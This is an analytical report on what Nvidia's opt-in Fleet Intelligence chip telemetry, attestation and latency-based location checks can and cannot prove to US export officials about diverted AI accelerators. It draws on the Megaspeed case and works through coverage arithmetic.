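# What voluntary monitoring of AI chip location and use can prove to export-control authorities

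## How opt-in chip monitoring began and what export officials need to know

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Most accelerators that matter for US export policy are graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designs for data centers. US rules restrict where exporters may send these chips and who may receive them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues export licenses and enforces the rules.

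BIS has few ways to learn where a chip ends up after it leaves the country. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that could help, although it advertised the software for other purposes. The company that runs the servers, called the operator, could choose to install a small program called an agent, which sends data about each chip to a service that Nvidia hosts. Within a year Nvidia had released the software for free as Fleet Intelligence and had announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

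### Why the United States restricts the chips, and how they get away

Accelerators run chatbots and image generators, as well as more specialized systems, including some that can help people make biological weapons (Reuters, *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025). Presidents Biden and Trump both tightened the export limits in steps. The broader argument is about competition with China. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, argued in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) that export controls preserve American technological, economic and military advantages. Nvidia has disputed part of this. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's earlier claim that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology (Mollman, *Jensen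 Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

The restrictions work mainly through licenses. An exporter has to establish how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to and where the buyer has its headquarters, because these facts together determine whether the sale needs a license. BIS can also license sales to China, and has done so for some Nvidia chips (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow.

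Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation, dominated the hearings. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes what happened, drawing partly on New York Times reporting. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever in the world they operate. Three weeks later a newly incorporated Singapore entity took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running a data center, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It still won the Chinese company Alibaba as its anchor customer, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. The sellers needed no license, because on paper the buyer was Singaporean. Senator Chris Van Hollen, citing Bloomberg, put Megaspeed's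 imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion or more, according to the hearing transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026).

Nvidia reportedly placed Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire writes that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible source was Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US government's Entity List of restricted companies. Sellers do not need a license to supply Aivres because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

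None of this proves that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Huang told the senators he believed it had not, and the inquiries are still open. But whatever investigators find, billions of dollars' worth of chips went to a company that no licensing officer had been called on to review.

In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling, Reuters reported. Charges against several China-linked networks in late 2025 involved more than $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to Chinascope's summary of coverage from Taiwan. Smuggling allegations often involve third countries. By March 2025, Malaysia was reportedly tracking the Nvidia chips that passed through it, under pressure from Washington (Lim, *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips*, 2025).

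A Chinese customer may not need to possess a chip, because it can rent computing power over a network from a data center abroad, an arrangement known as remote access. The Commerce Department announced a rule against this on November 16, 2026, arguing that computing services from third countries could otherwise bypass the export restrictions, as IANS reported in *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

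### Why BIS loses sight of a chip after the sale

BIS learns most about a chip when someone applies for a license to export it. After that, unless a license condition requires otherwise, the records of where the chip goes are held privately by the server maker, the reseller and the data center. There are often one or two companies between Nvidia and the operator. According to *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026), Nvidia was reported in late November 2026 to have stopped shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, and the deliveries in question were those of Dell, Super Micro and other server makers. By McGuire's account, Huang told the Senate that, as Nvidia's chief executive, he could not answer for the companies to which Nvidia's customers sold chips.

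Nvidia inspects some sites. Huang told Van Hollen that staff compare the inventory in a data center with what Nvidia shipped, and that this had turned up no evidence at Megaspeed for the diversion claims. The method requires a complete list of sites and access to everything in them, and Nvidia seems to have had neither at Megaspeed. Huang said Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates through media reports, and that it stopped selling to the company after visits to its data centers gave the impression that Megaspeed was keeping some of the boxes from inspection.

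So nobody outside the industry, and perhaps nobody in it, knows how many chips have been diverted. McGuire considers that number the most important thing the hearings were meant to establish, but Huang did not provide it. McGuire proposes that investigators search the records of Nvidia and all its customers to determine how many chips went to which data centers. The need for such a search in December 2026 shows how little BIS knows about where chips are.

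Nvidia's public assurances have not resolved doubts about chip diversion. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited recent criminal cases to question the accuracy of those assurances (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations*, 2026). Six months later, Huang conceded to the same committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

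### Where the chip is, who holds it and who uses it

To determine whether a chip has been diverted, an export official needs to know where it is, which company has it, who owns that company, who runs work on it, and for what purpose. A license can limit any of these, and evidence about one may be useless for the others.

If every chip Megaspeed bought had sat in a Southeast Asian data center and truthfully reported its position from the first day, a licensing officer would have had good evidence of where the chips were. The officer would still not have known whether the Singapore entity had a Chinese parent, which determined whether the sale needed a license in 2023. Position reports would also not have revealed that the anchor customer was Alibaba. At the time, the rules did not stop a Chinese company from renting large numbers of chips that it could not buy. Since November 2026 they do,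 so the use of a chip can become unlawful even if its location and customer stay the same.

Advocates of location checks openly acknowledge this limit because it helps them answer privacy concerns. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for such checks, stresses that the software would confirm a chip's approximate region and would not reveal which models the chip trains or what data it processes. Fleet Intelligence collects much more than location. Its data on power draw and utilization can show an official that a chip is busy, but not on whose behalf it is running.

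Enrolling a chip is also weak evidence that a company holds it, because Nvidia offers the software to cloud tenants, who rent machines that belong to someone else, as well as to chip owners and operators.

The closest thing to evidence of how chips are used comes from outside the monitoring software. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Nvidia now wants neoclouds (cloud companies whose main business is renting out accelerators) to list their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips to them. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. If the report is right, Nvidia will hold declarations that BIS could ask for. However, the declarations will be self-reported, and neoclouds will make them when they most want chips.

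### From fleet dashboard to anti-smuggling tool

Two accounts of Nvidia's location software appeared in December 2025, and they had little in common. On December 10 Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that it had built technology that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. The company had been demonstrating it privately for some months. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), the Reuters story as published by The Star, described it as optional software that customers could install and that would use security features already in the chips. The Decoder explained that the software would estimate location from delays in network communication, not from GPS. Lawmakers had been preparing a bill on location checks since the spring, and Chinascope said the feature was widely seen as a response to pressure from Congress and the White House.

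Nvidia's own announcement, *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, mentioned neither smuggling nor export controls. It described an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for spotting power spikes, overheating, failing parts and inconsistent software settings. The feature closest to location tracking was a dashboard view that grouped machines by the site under which they were enrolled. Much of the post reads as reassurance. The software agent would be open source, so customers could check what it sent, and it would only read data, not change a chip's configuration. The company also wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors." (A kill switch would let someone disable a chip from afar.) Outlook Business reported in *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* that Nvidia, when asked specifically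 about location verification, said this too would be opt-in.

In that post, Nvidia called the data "customer managed and customizable." Customer control is a sensible promise to make to a data center manager who worries about being monitored by a supplier, but it is a drawback in a record that an auditor will later rely on.

Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026. *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization* offered the service free for three generations of data center chips: Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support attestation, a signed statement from the chip that proves its identity and the state of its firmware. Nvidia named the cloud companies Lambda and IREN as early users, and Lambda's chief scientific officer praised the alerts and the overview of the fleet. The announcement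 again did not mention export control, and it did not describe a location check. Up to this point, a company could decide on ordinary engineering grounds whether to install Fleet Intelligence.

That changed in November. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, published by Tom's Hardware on November 6, relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Nvidia uses that title for companies whose main business is offering end customers hosted software and services on its products. The report included no statement from Nvidia. A provider without the title would not have to register, and the Megaspeed case suggests that a determined buyer can get chips even when Nvidia refuses to sell to it.

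Nvidia published its own statement on November 30, the day before House investigators were due to question Huang. In *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs*, Nvidia wrote that it "will require Fleet Intelligence" for non-US neocloud providers, and described the software as a secure tool with which customers can verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after shipment. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Bloomberg's reporters saw the wider package as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia's description of the software has changed just as much. Three days after the announcement, in the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate that the company had developed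 and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", a purpose the two launch posts had given no hint of. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

Nvidia's paragraph announcing the requirement leaves out details that a compliance officer needs. Nvidia gave no start date, as Voltgrid News pointed out in *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It did not define "neocloud", so a telephone company that rents out GPUs as a sideline cannot tell whether the requirement applies to it. "Non-US" describes the provider, not the site, so the requirement seems to exclude an American neocloud's data center in Malaysia. Nvidia also did not say whether providers must enroll chips already running or only new purchases, or what share of their chips they must enroll.

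It also did not name a penalty. The obvious one would be restricting supply, since Nvidia decides who gets scarce chips. But that is a guess, and the threat would matter less to a neocloud that buys its servers from a third party.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 data center GPUs worldwide. For scale, Nvidia said in its May post that its own cloud service runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The company did not break the Fleet Intelligence figure down by country, chip generation or customer type, so officials cannot tell from it whether the software is running in the places where diversion is likely.

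### Free choice, commercial condition, legal duty

Smugglers can avoid opt-in monitoring by not installing the software. An operator that plans to send chips to China has more reason than anyone to leave it off, because truthful reports from those chips would expose the scheme. Honest operators give up little by installing it and get a useful dashboard, but some may still decline because they already run their own monitoring or do not want to stream data about their machines to a supplier. Export officials therefore cannot tell whether an operator is smuggling just from its decision not to install the software.

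The extent of this problem depends on what an operator loses by not opting in. Over the past year, Fleet Intelligence has moved from the first row of the table below to the second.

| Degree of voluntariness | Who sets the terms | What an operator loses by not reporting | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | The operator | Alerts and a dashboard | Fleet Intelligence for most customers since its release |
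| Condition of a commercial benefit | Nvidia or another supplier | Partner status, perhaps supply | Would-be Cloud Partners in Southeast Asia; non-US neoclouds under the November 30 announcement |
| Legal duty | BIS, through a rule or a license condition, or Congress | The license, with possible fines or prosecution | Nothing that Nvidia has announced so far |

News coverage blurs the distinction between the lower two rows. Stanciuc, for example, writes that Nvidia will make the tool "mandatory" for non-US neoclouds, which is true between Nvidia and its customers. An enforcement analyst would be mistaken to use the word that way in a case file. Ignoring Nvidia's requirement does not in itself break US export law, though a neocloud that ignores it may have broken the law in other ways.

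A commercial condition can become a legal duty for a single company. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a base in Malaysia, where exports of advanced chips now need a license. He told Martin, for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), that if the software "can help us get approved over there by promising to implement it", the company would do so. If BIS then made that promise a license condition, the company would have to send its reports to the government and would violate the license if it stopped.

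Each step down the table changes which operators report and why. While installation is a free choice, an official can assume that most operators who enroll wanted the dashboard, but can infer very little about those who don't. Once partner status or a supply of chips depends on installation, operators who would have preferred to stay out have a reason to enroll, including any who divert chips. An operator that diverts chips can satisfy Nvidia by installing the agent on the servers it intends to keep, and leave it off the ones it intends to ship.

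## What a single location report proves

Suppose a neocloud in Johor, Malaysia, holds a license for several thousand Blackwell chips and installs the agent on its servers. A licensing officer asks for a Fleet Intelligence report. The entry for one server shows eight chips with the status "Verified" and the location "Malaysia". The officer can rely on the status much more than on the location, because each chip signed evidence of its identity with a key that Nvidia's design keeps inside the chip, whereas a neocloud employee may have typed in the location.

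### From installation to report

A company that uses the service chooses which of its servers report, because it enrolls each one separately. It must first apply for access, and Nvidia reviews the application, according to Nvidia's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*. The company then installs the agent on a server. An administrator creates a token (a secret string that admits new machines to the account) in the portal and runs an enrollment command on the server. The server appears in the portal one to five minutes later, according to Nvidia's *Inventory*.

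The enrollment command can also include a compute zone, the label for the site. Nvidia's *Usage* lists this label as optional, and the operator can later overwrite or clear it.

Once enrolled, the agent reads the chips' power draw, temperature, utilization and memory use, along with basic facts about the server and its network links. The readings pass from the chip through Nvidia's driver and a layer of management software to the agent, as a diagram in Nvidia's *Architecture* shows. All of this software runs on the operator's equipment.

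By default, the agent sends health data every minute and a hardware inventory every hour, and it runs an attestation every 24 hours. The operator can change all three intervals in a settings file and can switch off the inventory and the attestation, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*. The inventory report has no field for these settings, so an auditor has to ask which ones applied.

Attestation gives the operator much less control over the result. Nvidia's service gives the agent a nonce, a random number used once to guard against someone replaying an old reply. The chip measures its firmware, producing what are in effect fingerprints of the code, and signs the measurements. The agent forwards this evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia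 also checks the signature and the chip's certificate, including whether it has revoked that certificate. Nvidia's *Get detailed node information* lists the individual results.

In version 1.2.1 of the agent's published code, documented in Nvidia's *attestation* (2026), each evidence record collected for this step holds the chip's architecture, its certificate, the driver and firmware versions, the nonce and the signed evidence. The record has no separate field for a location or an owner.

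Fleet Intelligence does not offer attestation on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, so those chips can enroll and send telemetry but cannot provide signed evidence for anything in the report. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* states that attestation applies only to systems outside confidential-computing mode, a setting that protects a tenant's work from the operator. Some Blackwell servers will therefore also lack signed evidence.

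The Hopper gap comes from the service rather than the hardware. Nvidia's separate attestation toolkit can collect evidence from Hopper chips, according to Nvidia's *GPU Evidence*. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that researchers have built a rudimentary location check for the H100. Nvidia could presumably close the gap with software, but until it does, an officer should treat a Hopper report as the operator's own account of its machines.

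The portal displays the results by machine and by site, and the operator can export them as an inventory report. The fields in Nvidia's *Get inventory report* include serial numbers, chip identifiers, the compute zone, a public internet address, a city and country with coordinates, the attestation result and the time of the last check. The operator can ask Nvidia to sign the exported file, and a recipient can verify that signature with the commands in Nvidia's *CLI guide*.

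A valid signature shows that the file came from Nvidia and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't make the information the operator entered earlier any more reliable. If an administrator set the wrong city, Nvidia will still sign the file.

### Who vouches for each entry

| Who vouches | Entries |
|---|---|
| The chip, by signature (Blackwell and Vera Rubin only) | Its identity and firmware measurements, tied to a fresh nonce |
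| Nvidia, which runs the service | The attestation result, the agent's last check-in, removal of a server from the inventory |
| The operator, through software on its servers | Serial numbers, number of chips, driver version, power and utilization |
| The operator, by declaration | The compute zone, and the zone's city, country and coordinates |
| Not stated in Nvidia's documentation | The source of the location and public internet address listed for each server |

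A signed identity is stronger evidence than a printed serial number. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment already shipped to China. An inspector who reads only the stickers could miss the substitution, but a replica cannot sign a fresh nonce with a genuine chip's key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening with serial numbers, then confirming with attestation of a powered-on chip.

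This protection does not extend to the rest of the report, however. The results listed in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* suggest that its wider attestation system can check the driver as well as the firmware, but the Fleet Intelligence record lists reference checks only for the firmware. The chip's signature covers neither the agent nor the site label, so the same chip would pass attestation in Shenzhen as well as in Johor.

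Even serial numbers can be wrong in a report, because software on the server reads them. Nvidia fixed a bug that gave GB200 chips duplicate serial numbers in the inventory, according to the release notes for its *Fleet Intelligence*. An officer comparing a report with a shipping list could have mistaken the duplicates for fraud. The attestation result contains a separate device identifier, and Nvidia, as the manufacturer, is the obvious party to ask to match that identifier to the serial number on the license.

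The full attestation result is also worth requesting along with the status. Nvidia's sample record shows the status "Verified" beside an overall attestation result of "false" and an error about a mismatched nonce. These are placeholder values, but an officer who received a real record like this would need an explanation before relying on it.

The compute zone is clearly a declaration. In an earlier version of the service, customers created zones by hand in the portal and assigned machines to them; Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives data centers, states and countries as examples. Since version 1.4.2 the agent has supplied the label, but it passes along whatever the operator gave it at enrollment. The zone's geographic details have no better source, because a customer's administrator can set the city, country and coordinates through the interface described in Nvidia's *Update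 compute zone*.

Each server also has its own location field, and Nvidia does not state how it fills that field. Nvidia could copy the coordinates the operator set for the zone, which would fit how the service stores them in Nvidia's *Get node groups*. It could look up the server's public internet address, which is independent of the label but can mislead when a company routes its traffic through a gateway in another city. It could also use a timed measurement. These methods deserve very different weight, so the officer needs to know which one produced the entry.

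The operator names the compute zones in Nvidia's dashboard, so a zone cannot prove where a processor physically is. Press coverage has sometimes missed this. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed to the zones and treated the software as able to detect processors' physical locations. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a latency-based location check, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. But the documented inventory report has no field for a round-trip time or a margin of error. If Nvidia runs the check, an officer will have to ask for its results separately.

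A newer version of the interface also lets Nvidia take data from a server's management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to supervise the machine. This provides a check that does not depend on the agent. It helps less with location, because the public address is blank in the controller view, according to Nvidia's *Get nodes overview and states*.

### From a round-trip time to a distance

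A latency-based location check starts from a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server records the round-trip time, *t*. Signals in optical fiber travel at a speed, *c_f*, of about 200,000 km per second, or two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to cover the distance *d* twice, which gives an upper limit:

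*d* ≤ *c_f* · *t* / 2

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km of the server.

The chip is probably much closer than the maximum distance calculated from its reply time. Indirect cable routes, router delays and the time the chip needs to sign its reply all lengthen the round trip, which raises that maximum. This is why only short round trips are usually informative. A reply after 60 milliseconds allows any distance up to 6,000 km, and the delay may simply be due to a congested network.

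Suppose the landmark server for the chips in Johor is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km away, so a valid 10-millisecond reading rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland. It does not prove that the chips are in Malaysia, because the 1,000 km circle also contains Singapore and a large part of Indonesia, including Jakarta. If the license names one data center, the reading cannot confirm that the chips are there.

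More servers can narrow the area. If another landmark in Jakarta got a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 400 km of Jakarta. That would put it in Indonesia, hundreds of kilometers from the licensed site, and the officer would have a possible violation to investigate even though the chip was far from China. But no realistic set of readings can show whether a chip is in Johor or Singapore, because only a narrow strait separates them and the difference in travel time is smaller than ordinary network delays.

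The same 10-millisecond reply would be nearly useless if the landmark were in Hanoi, because the circle of possible locations would include Guangzhou and Shenzhen. The Chinese border is less than 200 km from Hanoi, so the reply would have to arrive within about 1 millisecond to rule out China. An officer therefore needs both the landmark's position and the reply time, and an entry such as "country: Malaysia" gives neither.

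Avellar and Grunewald rate this kind of check as highly effective but warn that people can falsify location readings. They recommend using it continuously as a first line of detection, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. That seems right, because a short, signed reply is much better evidence than a typed label but is not enough on its own to close a serious inquiry.

### What an accurate report leaves open

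Even if every entry for the Johor server is correct, the attestation describes only one moment. By default the next one comes a day later, which is long enough to fly a server from Malaysia to southern China. The portal's "last seen" time records when the agent last checked in, not when the server was last attested, which may have been many hours earlier. An officer who needs fresher evidence can ask for a new attestation during a call or a visit, since Nvidia lets operators run one on demand.

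Longer absences can also be hard to spot in the inventory report. When a server leaves the service and later enrolls again, Nvidia keeps its original enrollment date. A server that enrolled in January, was removed in June and was readmitted in August can therefore look as if it has been enrolled since January. The removal should appear in a separate log, described in Nvidia's *List node removal history*. By default that log returns only automatic removals, so the officer should also ask for deletions by users.

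Chips cannot answer a challenge while they are in a crate or switched off. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, a latency-based location check starts to work only after someone has installed the chips and connected them to a network. It shows little about shipping and warehousing, when chips may change hands several times. If all eight chips attest from Johor in March, the officer has evidence of their location that month but needs shipping and customs records to establish where they were in January.

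The inventory report has no field for ownership, and the account that enrolled a server may belong to a tenant. Each compute zone can have a contact name and email address, but the customer enters those too. Avellar and Grunewald propose searching corporate filings for hidden links between a buyer and a restricted company. They note that this check works before an export but cannot serve as continuing surveillance. If a Chinese company bought the Johor neocloud a year after the chip sale, neither the original background check nor the monitoring software would reveal it.

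### Whether power and utilization show who is using a chip

Telemetry can show that chips are busy, and it may also give clues about what they are doing. If hundreds of servers run near full power for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, they may be training a large model. The load from serving a chatbot tends to rise and fall with demand. These patterns are only rough guides, because a long scientific simulation can look much like training, and a popular chatbot can keep its servers busy around the clock.

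None of these patterns identifies a customer. If a tenant in Shanghai and a tenant in Kuala Lumpur ran the same program, the chips would draw about the same power. The components Nvidia lists for the agent cover the hardware and operating system, and none records a customer's name or the purpose of a job. Nvidia also disabled the agent's process-monitoring component by default in version 1.3.0, according to Nvidia's *Releases*. A list of running programs might help an investigator guess the type of work, but it would not show who had rented the machine or where that person was.

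Nvidia may hold slightly more information than the report shows. Version 1.3 of the service let cloud providers set their own alerts for their tenants' resources, so the service must be able to link some tenants' accounts to a provider's machines. An investigator could ask for those links, but a tenant's account might be a front, or the tenant might be re-renting the chips to someone else.

The most practical use of telemetry is to check what an operator has said elsewhere. Suppose the neocloud in Johor tells an auditor that customers are renting 2,000 of its 5,000 chips and that the rest are idle. If the telemetry shows 4,500 chips under heavy load, the company has to explain who is using the other 2,500. The explanation may be innocent, such as testing or the company's own research. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a related audit of how much computing capacity a cloud provider has allotted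 to each customer.

A mismatch of this kind is more informative than agreement, because the readings come from the operator's own machines and are unlikely to contradict the operator's account without a reason. If the figures agree, the officer learns that the stated capacity is plausible but still has to verify the customers' identities.

| Claim | Evidence in the report | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
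| The chips are genuine and their firmware is intact | A passed attestation with a matching nonce | Fleet Intelligence does not offer this for Hopper or in confidential-computing mode |
| These are the chips on the license | Serial numbers, plus the device identifier in the attestation | Software on the operator's server reads the serial numbers; Nvidia would need to match them to the signed identity |
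| The chips were running at a certain time | The time of the last attestation | The check may be a day old, or older if the operator changed the interval |
| The chips are at the named site | The compute zone and the listed location | The operator declares the zone; Nvidia does not state the source of the server's location |
| The chips are outside mainland China | A round-trip time, if Nvidia supplies one separately | The answer depends on the landmark's distance from the border |
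| The chips have stayed in one place since export | Past reports and the removal log | Shipping, storage and the time between checks remain unobserved |
| The licensee owns the chips | None; the account shows only who enrolled them | A tenant may have enrolled them, or the company may have a new owner |
| An approved customer is using the chips for an approved purpose | Power and utilization, which show activity | The readings do not identify the customer, its location or its purpose |

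## What the reporting chips say about the rest

The neocloud in Johor may own thousands of chips that do not appear in its inventory report. The licensing officer can say very little about them without knowing how many there are. Coverage is the number of chips that report divided by the number that should be at a place or in a population. Fleet Intelligence gives the officer the first number, but the second has to come from other records.

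### Finding the denominator

The officer needs two lists of serial numbers. The purchase list contains every chip the company should have, according to sales, shipping and license records. The reporting list comes from Fleet Intelligence. A chip on both lists is accounted for, as far as its report is reliable. A chip only on the purchase list is not reporting. A chip only on the reporting list also needs an explanation, because the company got it through a sale the officer does not know about.

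Repairs explain some of the mismatches. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 export-controlled GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate a company with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. After each replacement, one serial number stops appearing in the reports and an unrecognized one appears. Checking the company's repair log should resolve most of these mismatches.

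The purchase list is much harder to put together. BIS has quantities and end users from license applications and export filings, but as Avellar and Grunewald point out, these are running totals of past shipments and do not show what is at a site today. Federal recordkeeping rules generally do not require inventory logs. The exception is the Data Center Validated End User program, under which BIS approves data centers in advance and requires them to keep logs and report twice a year. For everyone else, the officer can check the number of chips against the quantity on a license, but needs serial numbers from the sellers' paperwork to match individual chips.

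Resale splits that paperwork among several companies. Data centers buy from resellers as well as from Nvidia and the server makers. The resellers, mostly small firms around the world, get their stock from a handful of large distributors such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro. A chip can pass through several companies on its way to Johor, and each may know only the next buyer. Nvidia and the server makers also have little legal reason to look further, since they are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know the reseller intends to divert the chips.

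Nvidia's sales figures have the same gap. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, chip vendors record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a server assembler. The chips may then take weeks or months to start running in a data center. Nvidia could therefore record a sale to a server maker in Taiwan two quarters before the chips first report from Malaysia.

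If the purchase records omit a seller, the company's coverage looks higher than it is. Suppose the records show 10,000 chips and 8,000 of them report, so coverage appears to be 80%. If the company also bought 2,000 chips from a reseller the officer doesn't know about, the true total is 12,000, coverage is 67%, and 4,000 chips are not reporting instead of 2,000. The records can also make coverage look too low, because chips that the company has lawfully sold or returned stay on the purchase list until someone removes them.

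Records should be better for new chips than for old ones. Martin reports that BIS now requires a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Each application will name an end user and a quantity. Avellar and Grunewald propose adding a central registry of serial numbers and owners. They concede that covering re-exports from third countries would require cooperation from foreign governments and re-exporters, which BIS may not get.

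Even a rough total can be useful. If an officer believes that a company has tens of thousands of chips, but its only known building could hold less than a quarter of them, something is probably wrong, even if no one has the serial numbers.

Something similar happened with Megaspeed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had cataloged servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 chips uncataloged. Some could have been in transit or in storage, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were diverted.

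### How much diversion the reports allow

Once the officer has a total, they can work out how much diversion is consistent with the reports. The method is partial identification, which the economist Charles Manski developed for data with missing answers. The analyst calculates the result for every value the missing answers could take and reports the whole range.

Let *c* be coverage, *r* the diverted share of the reporting chips and *s* the diverted share of the silent ones. The diverted share of all the chips, *D*, is then

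*D* = *c* · *r* + (1 − *c*) · *s*

The officer knows *c* and *r* but not *s*, which could be anything from 0 (no silent chip has been diverted) to 1 (every one has). Putting in those two values gives

*c* · *r* ≤ *D* ≤ *c* · *r* + (1 − *c*)

For the company with 10,000 chips, 8,000 of which report from the right place, *c* is 0.8 and *r* is 0. The diverted share is between 0 and 20%, or 0 to 2,000 chips. If 80 of those 8,000 had reported from the wrong country, *r* would be 1%, and the range would be 0.8% to 20.8%, or 80 to 2,080 chips.

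Both ranges are 20 percentage points wide because the width is always 1 − *c*, which depends only on coverage. Even if a company sends perfect reports from the same 8,000 chips every day for five years, the upper limit will still be 2,000 chips.

The formula assumes the reports are accurate, which the officer may not accept. If 3,000 of the 8,000 chips are Hoppers, no signed evidence supports their reports. A strict officer might count only the 5,000 Blackwell chips that have passed attestation and a latency-based location check. The possible diversion for the same company therefore depends on which evidence the officer accepts and what other evidence emerges.

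| What the officer relies on | Chips accounted for | Possible diversion |
|---|---|---|
| All 8,000 reports | 8,000 of 10,000 | 0 to 2,000 |
| Only the 5,000 chips with signed evidence and a timed location | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0 to 5,000 |
| All 8,000 reports, after 2,000 more purchases come to light | 8,000 of 12,000 | 0 to 4,000 |
| All 8,000 reports, plus 1,500 silent chips that an inspector finds in a storeroom | 9,500 of 10,000 | 0 to 500 |

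The same arithmetic applies to Megaspeed. If the press figures are right, Nvidia's catalog covered 63% of the chips Megaspeed had imported, so between 0 and about 50,000 could have been diverted. That count is consistent with both Huang's statement that the inspections turned up no evidence of diversion and the suspicions in the press.

A case file should not present the upper limit as an estimate, because chips can fail to report for ordinary reasons. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists several: some data centers cut their machines off from the internet for security, others sit behind firewalls, and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. For the company in the example, "2,000 chips are unaccounted for" states the fact without suggesting a cause, while "up to 2,000 chips may have been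 diverted" is also true but sounds like an accusation.

An inspector can lower the limit by checking a sample of the 2,000 silent chips. Suppose the inspector picks 100 of their serial numbers at random and the company produces every one of those chips. If 60 or more of the 2,000 were gone, the chance of that result would be less than 5%. So a day's work could lower the upper limit from 2,000 to about 60, with a small risk of error. This works only if the inspector picks the chips, because a hundred chosen by the company would show only that it still has those hundred.

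### The 100,000 monitored GPUs

Fleet Intelligence could monitor far more chips than the 100,000 or so that Nvidia reports. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of Nvidia's sales add up to about 9.5 million AI chips from the start of 2022 through October 2025. That total includes versions that Nvidia made for the Chinese market and about 900,000 A100s, an older model that Fleet Intelligence does not support.

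Huang's shipment figures allow a better comparison. He has said that Nvidia shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. The Blackwell figure counts the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so it equals 3 million packaged GPUs. Epoch AI gets similar numbers from Nvidia's revenue, at 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs. Anyone who compares a company's invoices with its inventory report should check that both use the same unit, because otherwise half the chips could appear to be missing.

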